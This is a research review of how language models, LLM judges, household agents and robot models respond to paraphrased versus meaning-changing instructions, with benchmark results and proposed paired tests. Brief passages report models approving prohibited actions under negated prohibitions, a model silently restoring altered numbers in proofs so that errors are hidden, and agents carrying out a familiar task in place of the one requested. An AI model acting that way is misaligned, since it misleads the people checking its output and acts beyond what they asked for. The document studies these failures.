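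The scoring is a bigger weakness than the small number of problems. Contradictory answers can have very similar embeddings, so a solution with the wrong final number can score almost as high as a correct one. Each version was also run only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so much of the variation may be random. The contrastive version had the most consistent effect, lowering the average score of all seven models by 0.09 to 0.45. But de Zarzà and colleagues say this version doesn't strictly preserve meaning, so the drop isn't clear evidence of excess sensitivity.

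### How much of it is the marking?

In an early report from 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that formatting alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 points on some benchmarks (cited in Bellibatlu and colleagues). Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that a large share of such variation comes from how researchers mark the answers.

One common method, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options and counts the most probable one as its answer, without having the model write a reply. If the prompt asks for a reply beginning "I have chosen option", a bare letter may be an unlikely continuation even for a model that can answer the question correctly. Another method compares the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer. Under the scoring rule for one of the benchmarks, "Fifty years" gets only half credit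 when the reference answer is "50 years". If a new prompt leads the model to phrase the same answer differently, its score changes.

Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers with the usual methods and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each answer matched the reference. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On competition mathematics, where the usual scoring already recognized equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results. Rigid matching therefore seems to cause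 the instability, and well-written scoring rules can avoid it without a language model.

This is strong evidence that the largest swings were largely measurement errors. It doesn't show that individual answers are stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Hua and colleagues had three students mark 3,600 answers to 300 questions, and for 27% of the questions the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. For Gemma 2 on the science questions, the answer changed between right and wrong on 7 of the 50 questions sampled, although overall accuracy barely moved. On a set of graduate-level science questions, this happened with 48%.

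Those percentages aren't inconsistency rates, because a single odd result among the 12 templates puts a question in the unstable group, even though only 11 of the 66 possible pairs of templates then disagree. Still, the percentages are hard to reconcile with the conclusion that templates have "minimal impact" on whether answers are correct.

The templates also changed only the text around the question, so the results don't directly contradict experiments that rewrite the question itself. Rigid marking can inflate the effects measured in those experiments too. In the SQuAD results of Kostić and colleagues, synonyms lowered the models' scores by an average of about 4.2 points when the answer had to match exactly, 3.4 when partial overlap counted, and 1.8 on a measure of similarity in meaning. These scales aren't fully comparable, but the pattern is what Hua and colleagues would predict.

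In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result in JSON, a standard data format. They used a base prompt and three paraphrases of it. With the base prompt, 98.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs contained readable JSON, but with two of the paraphrases only about 31% did. A strict parser would have recorded most of the outputs from those two paraphrases as failures, even though the chosen category mostly stayed the same across prompts.

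In a test of knowledge, the broken format is an artifact that better grading can remove. In an agent, it can prevent a tool call, which is a real failure.

### Judges that depend on wording

Hua and colleagues replaced rigid rules with a language model, which might also be sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense*, by Bellibatlu and colleagues, measures this sensitivity by having 25 models judge 880 items on four tasks: whether a statement is true, how coherent a summary is, which of two passages is more relevant to a query, and which of two responses is better. Each model judged each item twice under each of two instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", with the item unchanged.

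The judges had to choose from a small fixed set of labels, so the disagreement can't come from different phrasings of the same answer. The table shows how many more points agreement fell with rewording than with identical reruns. The averages exclude cases where reruns agreed less than 90% of the time.

| Judge | Truth | Coherence | Relevance | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.7 | 18.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
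| Llama 3 8B | 11.4 | 33.2 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0 | 18.0 | 3.6 | too few results |
| Kimi K3 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Coherence stands out partly because its five-point scale leaves more room for small disagreements. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. They had set 2 points as the smallest effect that matters in practice. After accounting for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, they could show an average loss above this threshold only for coherence and truth.

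These are the most recent models in any of the experiments described here. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, while an older Gemini Flash model lost 29.8 points on coherence. This suggests that newer models may be less sensitive, but the two models differ in more than age. Llama 4 Scout, which is newer than Llama 3 8B, was also the least stable of the 16. The benchmark includes no OpenAI models and leaves out several flagship models because of cost, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

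Nobody independently checked that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs require exactly the same judgment. But the pairs are short and all published, so readers can check them, which is much harder with thousands of machine-written paraphrases.

*JudgeSense* doesn't overturn the main result of Hua and colleagues. Their judge had an easier task, since it only compared an answer with a reference, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of the students. The judge also used the same instructions for every template within a benchmark, so its sensitivity to their wording did not cause variation between templates. *JudgeSense* does show that wording still has a measurable effect after rigid matching and random variation are removed, and that a judge working without a reference answer needs its own stability test.

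Subasic and colleagues report a much larger effect. They tested five models as judges on 12 datasets, with five versions of each judging prompt, in 825 conditions total. Agreement between versions averaged a κ of 0.40 in their results table, compared with 0.89 for identical reruns. (Their text gives 0.24 for the reworded prompts, and the reason for the difference is unclear.) People who rated items under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

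Some of this drop may again come from changes in meaning. Three annotators rated how far the prompts in each pair asked for the same task, giving an average of 76 out of 100. For example, one prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", while its paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but correct explanation could pass the first test and fail the second, so a careful judge might give different verdicts. But the human raters faced the same changes in meaning and still agreed more, so these changes probably don't explain the whole drop.

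The practical consequences varied by task. When the judges marked answers to SQuAD questions, changing the prompt altered 43% of the four models' rank positions. On one set of dialogues, the ranking never changed. The prompt also had little effect on the correlation with human scores. On three datasets with public human ratings, the best of the five versions improved on the original's correlation by at most 0.02. As with the science questions, many individual verdicts changed while the overall result stayed almost the same. This is tolerable when comparing two models over thousands of items, but not when a single verdict has to be right.

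An obvious remedy is to ask in several ways and combine the answers. Subasic and colleagues found that verdicts shared by more than half of the five prompts correlated better with human scores than a simple average did, for example 0.63 against 0.54 on one dataset. But this method excludes items without a majority, which are probably the hardest. When the researchers scored these items by their average instead, the advantage disappeared on two of the three datasets.

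## Different meaning, same answer

Suppose an agent deletes the logs older than 30 days whatever anyone asks it to do. It will pass every paraphrase test built from instruction A, with an inconsistency rate of zero. Only an instruction for a different task, such as B, which says "newer" instead of "older", can reveal its excess invariance. Researchers have proved that, in some settings, training a model to be stable can make this failure more common.

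### The paired test

Detecting this failure takes two edits of similar size, one that keeps the task and one that changes it. For A they could be:

- "Delete the log files older than thirty days" (same task)
- "Delete the log files newer than 30 days" (different task)

An agent passes if it still deletes the old logs after the first edit and deletes the recent ones after the second. An agent confused by any unfamiliar wording fails after the first edit, and an agent that ignores its instructions fails after the second. Each edit replaces one word, so the size of the edits can't explain a difference between the two results.

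The two results belong in one score. For N instructions, let sᵢ be 1 if the system responds correctly to the meaning-preserving edit of instruction i and 0 otherwise, and let cᵢ be the same for the meaning-changing edit. The joint score is

J = (1/N) Σ sᵢcᵢ

An agent that always does what the original instruction asked averages 50% over the two kinds of edit, but its joint score J is 0. The separate averages don't determine J, because a system that handles 80% of each kind could get both right for between 60% and 80% of the instructions.

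A model may get the changed version wrong because of excess invariance, or because the edit made the problem harder and the model made a new mistake. It therefore helps to also report a retention rate, which is the share of changed questions to which the model still gives the old answer.

Niu and Bansal's "Should-Change" edits of 2018 were an early version of this idea. In 2019, Zhang, Baldridge and He released PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a set of about 108,000 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words. Some pairs are paraphrases and some are not. For example, "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but describe different trips. Earlier training data contained few such pairs, and models trained on it classified fewer than 40% of the PAWS pairs correctly, which is worse than a coin toss. Adding PAWS examples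 to the training data raised accuracy to 85%.

A year later, Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, for which experts hand-edited test questions from ten existing datasets in small ways that usually changed the right answer. Their consistency measure counts a set only if the model gets every version right, so it works like the joint score above.

### Familiar problems with a changed condition

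*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models stop using a familiar method when it no longer works. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems, changing as little text as possible. Both versions have a new answer. The original method still solves the simple version but fails on the hard one.

In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are chosen at random to give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. Ten of the 120 possible groups do, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. This happens in a third of the cases where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new condition to "all three sit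 together" and answered 1/12.

| Accuracy (%) | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |

The simple versions serve as a control, showing that new numbers alone reduce these models' accuracy only a little. The hard versions were designed to need more advanced mathematics, so the further drop on them does not measure excess invariance. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to reusing the old assumptions or method, so most of these errors had other causes. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than a tenth of the errors repeated the old final answer, so what carried over was usually the method.

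Giving a model the original problem and its solution as an example helped it solve some hard versions but made it fail others it had solved without the example, for a net gain of under 5 points in most models. When Huang and colleagues used a hard version as a search query, embedding similarity almost always ranked the original problem first. An agent that looks up similar past cases would therefore tend to retrieve a solution that no longer applies.

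The drops are much larger in RoR-Bench, which Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Recitation over Reasoning*. It has 215 pairs of puzzles in Chinese, 158 in text and 57 with images. Annotators collected brain teasers and children's problems, then changed a few words to make the solution completely different. In one pair, two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they meet. The answer is 300/130, or about 2.3 hours. In the modified version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

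On the text puzzles, OpenAI's o1 fell from 86% to 30% and DeepSeek-R1 from 86% to 23%. The average drop across 25 model configurations was 52 points. Some of the drop occurs because Yan and colleagues chose originals that leading models could already solve. Also, 32 of the text pairs include a problem with no solution, where the model has to reject the question. But greater difficulty can't explain a gap this large, because many of the new puzzles, like the one about the cars, are easier than the originals.

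The models in both experiments are several generations old, so their scores are poor evidence of how often current models fail. There are signs that newer models still have the problem. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant does best to switch to the remaining door. In the variant it is better not to switch, but several models still recommended switching. This is a single problem, so it doesn't show how often models fail. Models that answered without reasoning first, including GLM 5 and Grok 4, did worst in the paper's comparison of classic and modified problems.

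### One number or one relation

Changing a number in a school arithmetic problem usually leaves it about as hard as before, so an old answer is easier to interpret. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made such edits in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They used 250 problems in 11 languages and three reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. For each model they kept only the questions it could solve without writing out any reasoning, because those are the ones it is most likely to have memorized. They then made two versions of each question, one with a single changed number and one paraphrased. In English the results were:

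| Model size | Old answer after number edit, no reasoning | The same, with reasoning | Right answer after paraphrase, no reasoning | The same, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14B | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32B | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

This comes close to the paired test, though the paraphrases changed more text than the number edits did, and Liu and colleagues scored the two separately. The rates for the old answer are also too high, for two reasons. About 10% of the number edits left the right answer unchanged, so a model that solved those questions correctly still counted as giving the old answer. That could account for about half of the 32B model's 20%. Each model also had ten attempts per question, and a single old answer among the ten counted. If the remaining 10% were spread evenly over questions and attempts, the 32B model would give the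 old answer in about 1% of single attempts. In practice, its failures were probably concentrated in a few questions.

*Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) edited relations in logic puzzles that had already been translated into formal notation. A program changed one operator in the notation, for instance "less than" to "greater than". A solver then computed the new answer, and a language model rewrote the affected sentence. "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" might become "The blue book is to the left of the yellow book", which is equivalent to swapping the two books, like the swapped cities in PAWS.

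Some of these edits change the puzzle's answer and others don't, which allows a comparison between edits of the same size. Edits that keep the answer still change what a clue means, so they are not paraphrases. On puzzles about putting objects in order, the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B rose by 3 points after edits that kept the answer and fell by 13 points after edits that changed it. It gave the old answer to 13% of the puzzles whose answer had changed. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, lost less than a point after either kind of edit and gave the old answer 3% of the time.

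On a second dataset, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements, Gemma's accuracy fell by 23 points after answer-changing edits, and it still gave the old answer in 28% of cases. But those questions have only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), so a model that chose a wrong answer at random would choose the old one half the time. The ordering puzzles usually offer more options, so they are better evidence. The experiment tested seven open models, all with at most 27 billion parameters.

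### Negation

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models in this line of work and reports some of the highest retention rates. It adds "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing benchmarks, which gives 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any city other than Madrid is a good answer. The retention rate is how often a model repeats its answer after the negation, among the questions it first answered correctly.

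| Model | Repeated the original answer |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% |

Hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain, so a model that answers "Madrid" may have treated "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but deliberately did not require them to sound natural. Reasoning before answering might also lower these rates, as it did with the number edits.

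Yoon and colleagues also looked inside Gemma 3 12B to see how negation changes its answer. They found that components that retrieve the original answer become weaker, others strengthen the general category (the answer should be a city), and a third group promotes particular answers within that category, such as Paris. Nothing in this process reliably rules out the original answer, so the model can still answer "Madrid" if it was very confident of that answer, or if Madrid is the city that the third group promotes.

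Negation causes the same changes when the model fails, but they are smaller. One component that helps retrieve the answer normally gives about 37% of its attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain". Negation cut this to 9% when the model changed its answer and to 17% when it repeated its original answer. Doubling the changes in the third group of components made the model give a different answer in 41% of the cases where it had failed. These results are some evidence that the model did not simply discard the negation as a typo.

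They then trained the model to shift further from its original answer the more confident it had been. On the benchmark used for training, the share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97%. On the other five, it rose from 47% to 85%, with almost no loss of general ability. Two standard training methods changed even more answers, but only about half of the new answers were still of the right kind, since a model can avoid "Madrid" by naming something that isn't a city.

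Agents more often encounter negation as a prohibition, such as "do not delete the archive". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. We would need the matching rates for wordings without negation to tell whether the models misread "not" or were generally willing to approve the action.

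### A robot told to "do something"

An even simpler check is to remove the task from the instruction. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* with π0 and its successor π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The tasks came from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites. In one condition, the researchers replaced every instruction with "do something" and recorded how often the robot still completed the original task.

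| Suite | π0, original instruction | π0, "do something" | π0.5, "do something" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 96.8% | 29.2% | 47.8% |
| Object | 98.8% | 43.4% | 56.2% |
| Goal | 95.8% | 2.2% | 10.8% |
| Long | 85.2% | 30.2% | 72.8% |
| Average | 94.2% | 26.3% | 46.9% |

The Goal suite explains much of the pattern. Its ten tasks all take place in the same scene, so the camera image doesn't show which one the user wants. A robot that always did the same task would score 10%, about what π0.5 scored. In the other suites, the scene and what the model learned in training are often enough to identify the task. Word order also mattered little, as π0 still succeeded 89% of the time when the words of each instruction were randomly shuffled.

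Completing the original task is an acceptable response to "do something", since almost anything would be. But if a robot can often succeed without being told what to do, its success on ordinary tests, where it is given a proper instruction, is weak evidence that it followed the instruction.

As a remedy, Zhan and colleagues propose training the robot on many paraphrases and amplifying the instruction's influence on its movements. This raises π0's success under "do something" to 64.9%, which they count as a gain in robustness. It hardly seems an improvement, because the robot now carries out a particular task more often when nobody has asked for it. They also write that amplifying the instruction may make the robot hesitate when a command is this vague, but the success rates suggest the opposite.

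### Memory, narrow training or a presumed typo

One explanation for excess invariance is that models recall the familiar version of a problem. This clearly happens. MetaMath-13B, an older mathematics model tested by Huang and colleagues, solved 32% of the original problems that came from a public training set, but only 7% of their simple versions. Recall can't be the whole explanation, though. One of the benchmarks that Yoon and colleagues used asks about family relationships in fictional worlds generated by a program, so no model could have memorized the answers. GPT-5.6 Luna still repeated its answer to 61% of the negated questions there, compared with 45% on a benchmark of real facts. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, old answers were also more common in Swahili than in English, although the English problems are probably much more widespread online. (The comparison is rough, because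 the models could solve fewer Swahili questions to begin with.)

A broader explanation is that the training data is too narrow. If every training example with a certain scene or phrasing calls for the same response, a model can fit the data without learning how the remaining words affect the meaning. This explanation fits the robot results, the earlier improvement on PAWS, and the success of training on negated questions, which carried over to benchmarks the model had not been trained on.

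The third explanation is that the model takes the change for a mistake and answers the question it thinks the user meant. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling models that the problems were correct and that they should "strictly follow the literal meaning of the problem". The average drop shrank only from 52 to 47 points, although o1's score on the modified puzzles rose from 30% to 41%. So this explains some of the failures, but probably not most of them, unless models often disregard such a warning. The warning also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the *original* puzzles from 82% to 44%, and models given the warning often became too strict about wording, for instance by questioning what "fair" means when asked whether a game is fair.

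Correction plays a larger part in Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*. They changed a single number or symbol in written proofs, then asked models to translate them into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For example, they might change a proof that goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 so that it says 2x = 16. A faithful translation would keep the 16, and the error would then show up when Lean checked the proof. On competition problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original number in 96% of the outputs that contained either the old or the new one. When the edit was in the theorem itself, it did so about 77% of the time.

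The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, and repairing a flawed proof helps a model meet that request. The repair may suit someone who wants a valid proof, but it hides the error from someone checking whether the written proof is correct.

Excess invariance is sometimes what the user wants. If someone types "delete the log files odler than 30 days", a good agent reads "odler" as "older". By the "same task" definition, an edit that is obviously a slip doesn't change the task, so keeping the old response is correct. Benchmarks built on strange questions may therefore overstate the problem. The ordering puzzles are a fairer test because a book can just as sensibly be on the left as on the right, so nothing in the edited puzzle looks like an error. On these puzzles, the seven models kept the old answer in 3% to 24% of cases.

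"Delete the log files newer than 30 days" is also a sensible request, for example when cleaning up after a faulty test run. An agent that suspects a mistake in the wording can ask before it deletes anything. If it silently carries out A instead, the user may not find out until the old logs are gone.

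## How rewording changes what an agent does

Most of the evidence on agents comes from simulations, where a program can check whether the agent completed its task. In these tests, agents usually succeed when the instruction has a new sentence structure but often fail when it uses another name for a familiar object.

### Household tasks with other names for things

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* introduces ALFWorld-Para, a benchmark of 6,554 tasks made by applying 29 kinds of rewording to ALFWorld's household instructions. The rooms, possible actions and success conditions are unchanged. The researchers tested five general models that received only a prompt, and eight agents with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters that had been trained on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

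Every model lost between 21% and 52% of its original success rate. The best agent on the original instructions, a 7B model trained with a method called GiGPO, fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. The kind of rewording made a large difference:

| Success rate | Original instruction | Same object names, action reworded | Words added to object names | Object names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, 7B, trained | 95.8% | 89.2% | 86.8% | 12.1% |
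| StraTA, 7B, trained | 92.1% | 89.6% | 85.5% | 15.0% |
| Mistral Small 3, 24B, prompted | 80.7% | 76.5% | 72.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3, 14B, prompted | 82.1% | 77.5% | 72.9% | 31.7% |

An example of added words is "hardcover book" for "book". In the last column, every object in the instruction gets a new name, so "put a book in sidetable" becomes "put a novel in the end table". The last two columns also include instructions whose action is reworded.

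The 61.8% success rate is therefore an average of two very different results. The GiGPO agent succeeds about 88% of the time on the 19 kinds of rewording that keep the original nouns, and about 12% of the time on the ten that replace them. If only one request in ten replaced the nouns, the same agent would succeed about 80% of the time, so the overall drop depends heavily on the benchmark's mix of rewordings.

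The same pattern appeared in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. Four trained 7B agents averaged 50.9 points on the original instructions, between 50.4 and 52.2 when only the action was reworded, and 29.9 when the objects had new names.

### Knowing a word and acting on it

The models still seemed to know other words after training on a few fixed sentence patterns, so lost vocabulary probably doesn't explain the effect of rewording. When researchers showed each model a list of all 82 kinds of object in ALFWorld and asked which one a phrase such as "end table" referred to, the 7B models were right almost 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% for guessing. Training made hardly any difference to their accuracy.

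The trained agents still often failed to act on this knowledge. When the object they needed was in view, they took it more than 90% of the time if the instruction used its original name, but only 20–56% of the time if it used another name. Because these rates are measured per step, an agent that ignores a book on four steps and picks it up on the fifth scores 20%, even though it ends up with the right book.

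A rough calculation also suggests that vocabulary is not the main problem. If a model correctly interprets 78% of the new names, it gets both names in an instruction right about 61% of the time. Multiplying this by the GiGPO agent's 88% success rate with familiar names gives an expected success rate of about 54%, far above the actual 12%.

But the vocabulary test is easier than the task, because it shows every possible object at once. Suppose the agent has to fetch a "novel" and sees an object labelled "book" on the desk. An object labelled "novel" might still be in a drawer that the agent hasn't opened. Waiting for an exact match always worked in training, where the instructions used the same labels as the rooms. The agent seems to have difficulty deciding that the two names refer to the same thing, which the researchers call binding.

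Another experiment supports this explanation. At each step, the researchers asked the agent's own model, in a separate query, which of the objects seen so far the instruction referred to, and then put the answer into the instruction. The success rate with new names rose from 12.1% to 23.9% for the GiGPO agent and from 15.0% to 41.9% for the StraTA agent. The models could use more of their knowledge when asked directly. A good score on a test of vocabulary or paraphrased questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent built on the same model will act correctly.

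### A repair that rewrites the instruction

The researchers' repair, BINDIntent, leaves the agent as it is and edits the instruction while the agent explores:

1. A parser picks out the phrases that refer to objects, such as "novel" and "end table".
2. At every step, the program compares the embedding of each phrase with those of all the labels seen so far, and keeps the closest label. At first it accepts only exact matches, but it gradually allows larger distances.
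3. From the distances so far, it estimates the probability p that an unopened container would not reveal a closer match. With k unopened containers, the probability that the current match remains the best is P = pᵏ.
4. The higher P rises, the more likely the program is to commit to the match. Once it commits, it replaces the phrase in the instruction with the label.

If p is 0.9 and ten containers are unopened, P is 0.35. When two are left, P is 0.81. The program therefore tends to wait at first and accept "book" later, when an object labelled "novel" is less likely to turn up.

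This raised the GiGPO agent's success with new names from 12.1% to 57.6%, and its overall success from 61.8% to 77.4%. A version that always used the closest label seen so far, without waiting, reached 41.9% with new names, but its success with the original names fell from 89.2% to 62.5% because it replaced correct words with the names of whatever the agent had found first.

The formula also creates a risk when the user asks for something that isn't there. Once no unopened containers remain, k is 0 and P is 1, and the program will accept the nearest label if the permitted distance has grown large enough. This problem can't show up in ALFWorld-Para because every instruction refers to objects that exist. A household robot with this repair might bring a spoon when asked for a ladle, which would replace excess sensitivity with excess invariance.

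The largest model in these experiments has 24 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

### One word in a robot's instruction

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, looked for the smallest edits with the largest effects on π0 and π0.5, the two robot models that often completed their usual task when told to "do something". They tested π0.5 on LIBERO and π0 on a different simulated benchmark, running each wording 50 times or more. Some of the results were:

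| Model | Wording | Success | Edited wording | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" | 100% | "switch on the hot plate" | 2% |
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" | 100% | "turn on the stove" | 6% |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" | 69% | the same without "purple" | 8% |

Whether the first pair is a fair test depends on whether "hot plate" is a true synonym for "stove". Strictly, it isn't, because a hot plate is often a small portable appliance, while a stove may include an oven. Under the "same task" definition, the two instructions are equivalent if the scene contains only one thing that heats food. Watts and Cui removed pairs in which the losing phrase might refer to more than one object, and they kept this one. But another group chose the safer words "stovetop" and "cooktop" when writing synonyms to train its own robot model (*CoTinyVLA*, 2026). "Hot plate"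 also contains the word "plate", and many LIBERO scenes include a plate, so some of the failures may come from confusing the two.

The second pair is better evidence because both phrases name the stove and the one that failed is the more ordinary request. In another case, π0 did 44 points better with "pepsi" than with "Pepsi" in the instruction, a difference that can't have changed the task.

These are extreme cases, because Watts and Cui had a language model propose pairs that were likely to differ. They tested 426 pairs on π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so about 21 would look significant by chance. Chance can't explain gaps of more than 90 points. On tasks π0.5 had been trained on, 44% of the pairs differed significantly, but on other tasks only 5% did, which chance could explain.

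Natural paraphrases had a much smaller effect on π0.5, which still succeeded 93.6% of the time on tasks from its training. π0 did worse when Watts and Cui tested it on requests from people aged 11 to 85, who watched a video of each task and asked for it in their own words. It succeeded with 23.0% of these requests, compared with 36.1% for the standard instructions. The 36.1% figure comes from only 12 instructions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

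Watts and Cui also tried to reduce the robot's sensitivity to wording without retraining it. They collected thousands of phrasings, scored by how well the robot handled them, and had a language model summarize these in 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never using "dish". A second model then applied the rules to each new instruction before the robot moved. With the best set of rules, success on the human requests rose from 23.0% to about 28%. A rewriter without the rules reached about 25%, so part of the gain came from rewriting alone.

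No fixed set of rewording rules works for every task. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised π0's success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. As with BINDIntent, the rewriter may also change the task. For example, a rule that replaces "dish" with "plate" produces the wrong instruction when the user means a bowl.

### Ten instructions in 4,092 versions

LIBERO-Para is a more systematic test, with 4,092 rewordings of the ten instructions in LIBERO's Goal suite. According to *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 870 rewordings change the words for the action, 259 change the words for the object, and 2,963 change both. The Goal suite is a good choice because its tasks share a scene, so a model can't identify the task from the scene alone.

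Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six publicly released robot models on it, three times each:

| Model | Goal suite, standard wording | LIBERO-Para | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.7% | 82.2% | 15.5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 97.9% | 75.7% | 22.2 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 99.3% | 74.3% | 25.0 |
| π0.5 | 97.9% | 71.3% | 26.6 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.9% | 70.5% | 27.4 |
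| FastWAM | 96.5% | 51.2% | 45.3 |

Only the GR00T-N1.7, π0.5 and FastWAM runs met the researchers' requirements for strict comparisons. Even among these three, the scores differ by less than 3 points on the standard instructions but by 23 on the reworded ones.

High scores on the standard instructions are weak evidence that a robot model understands language. Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026), in *CoBoVLA*, mention a tiny robot model that looks up a task number instead of reading a sentence and still scores 95.8% on LIBERO. They also found that some versions of the LIBERO software reword five of the ten Goal instructions without warning. On those five tasks, a small robot model called SmolVLA succeeded in 37 of 50 attempts with the standard wording and 11 of 50 with the changed wording.

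Models can rank differently on a different set of paraphrases. Wang and colleagues also tested models on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus, where the average score was 13.5 points higher than on LIBERO-Para. Cosmos Policy ranked second of six on LIBERO-Plus but fifth on LIBERO-Para. One likely reason for the higher scores is that LIBERO-Plus covers all four LIBERO suites, and in most of them the scene helps to identify the task.

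CoBoVLA, the system built by Arora and colleagues, makes it possible to see what the robot did when it failed, which a success rate alone doesn't show. It first turns the instruction into a short code for the task, then plans and moves without access to the words. On LIBERO-Para, it produced the right code for 3,459 of the 4,092 instructions and succeeded on 91.0% of these, close to its 91.4% with standard wording. When the code was wrong, success fell to 27.2%.

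In 181 cases, the wrong code belonged to another of the ten tasks, and the robot did that other task in 175 of them. When "sideboard" replaced "cabinet" in "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", the system treated 32 of 34 such instructions as "put the bowl on the plate". The robot could move flawlessly and still produce the wrong result, a failure that is harder for a user to catch in advance than hesitating or stopping.

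CoBoVLA had learned from more than 27,000 paraphrases, but paraphrase training doesn't always help this much. When Arora and colleagues trained SmolVLA on the same set, its success on a sample of LIBERO-Para rose from 8% to 36.5%, but its success with standard instructions fell from 83% to 67%. They also point out that LIBERO-Para has only ten underlying instructions, so a program that matched each rewording to the closest one might do well too, though they didn't test this.

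The quality of the paraphrases matters for both training and testing. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), one model paraphrased the instructions, and each paraphrase had to pass a judge based on another model and have a cosine similarity of at least 0.55 with the original. The similarity threshold is probably too weak to catch a paraphrase that reverses the original meaning, since contradictory texts often have similar embeddings, so catching these errors depends mostly on the judge.

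### Doing the old task when asked for a new one

A robot can also score well on paraphrases by ignoring the instruction. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding* describes a better design, a robot version of the paired test that starts the robot from the same state with each of three instructions: the standard one, a paraphrase, and one for a different task.

Results from LIBERO-Pro, another variant of LIBERO, show why the third instruction is needed. One of its tests assigns a new task in a familiar scene. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 completed the new task only 0.75% of the time. Watts and Cui attribute such failures to memorized movements that the robot repeats regardless of the instruction. So besides failing at a familiar task because of one new word, π0.5 can also do a familiar task when the user asks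 for a different one.

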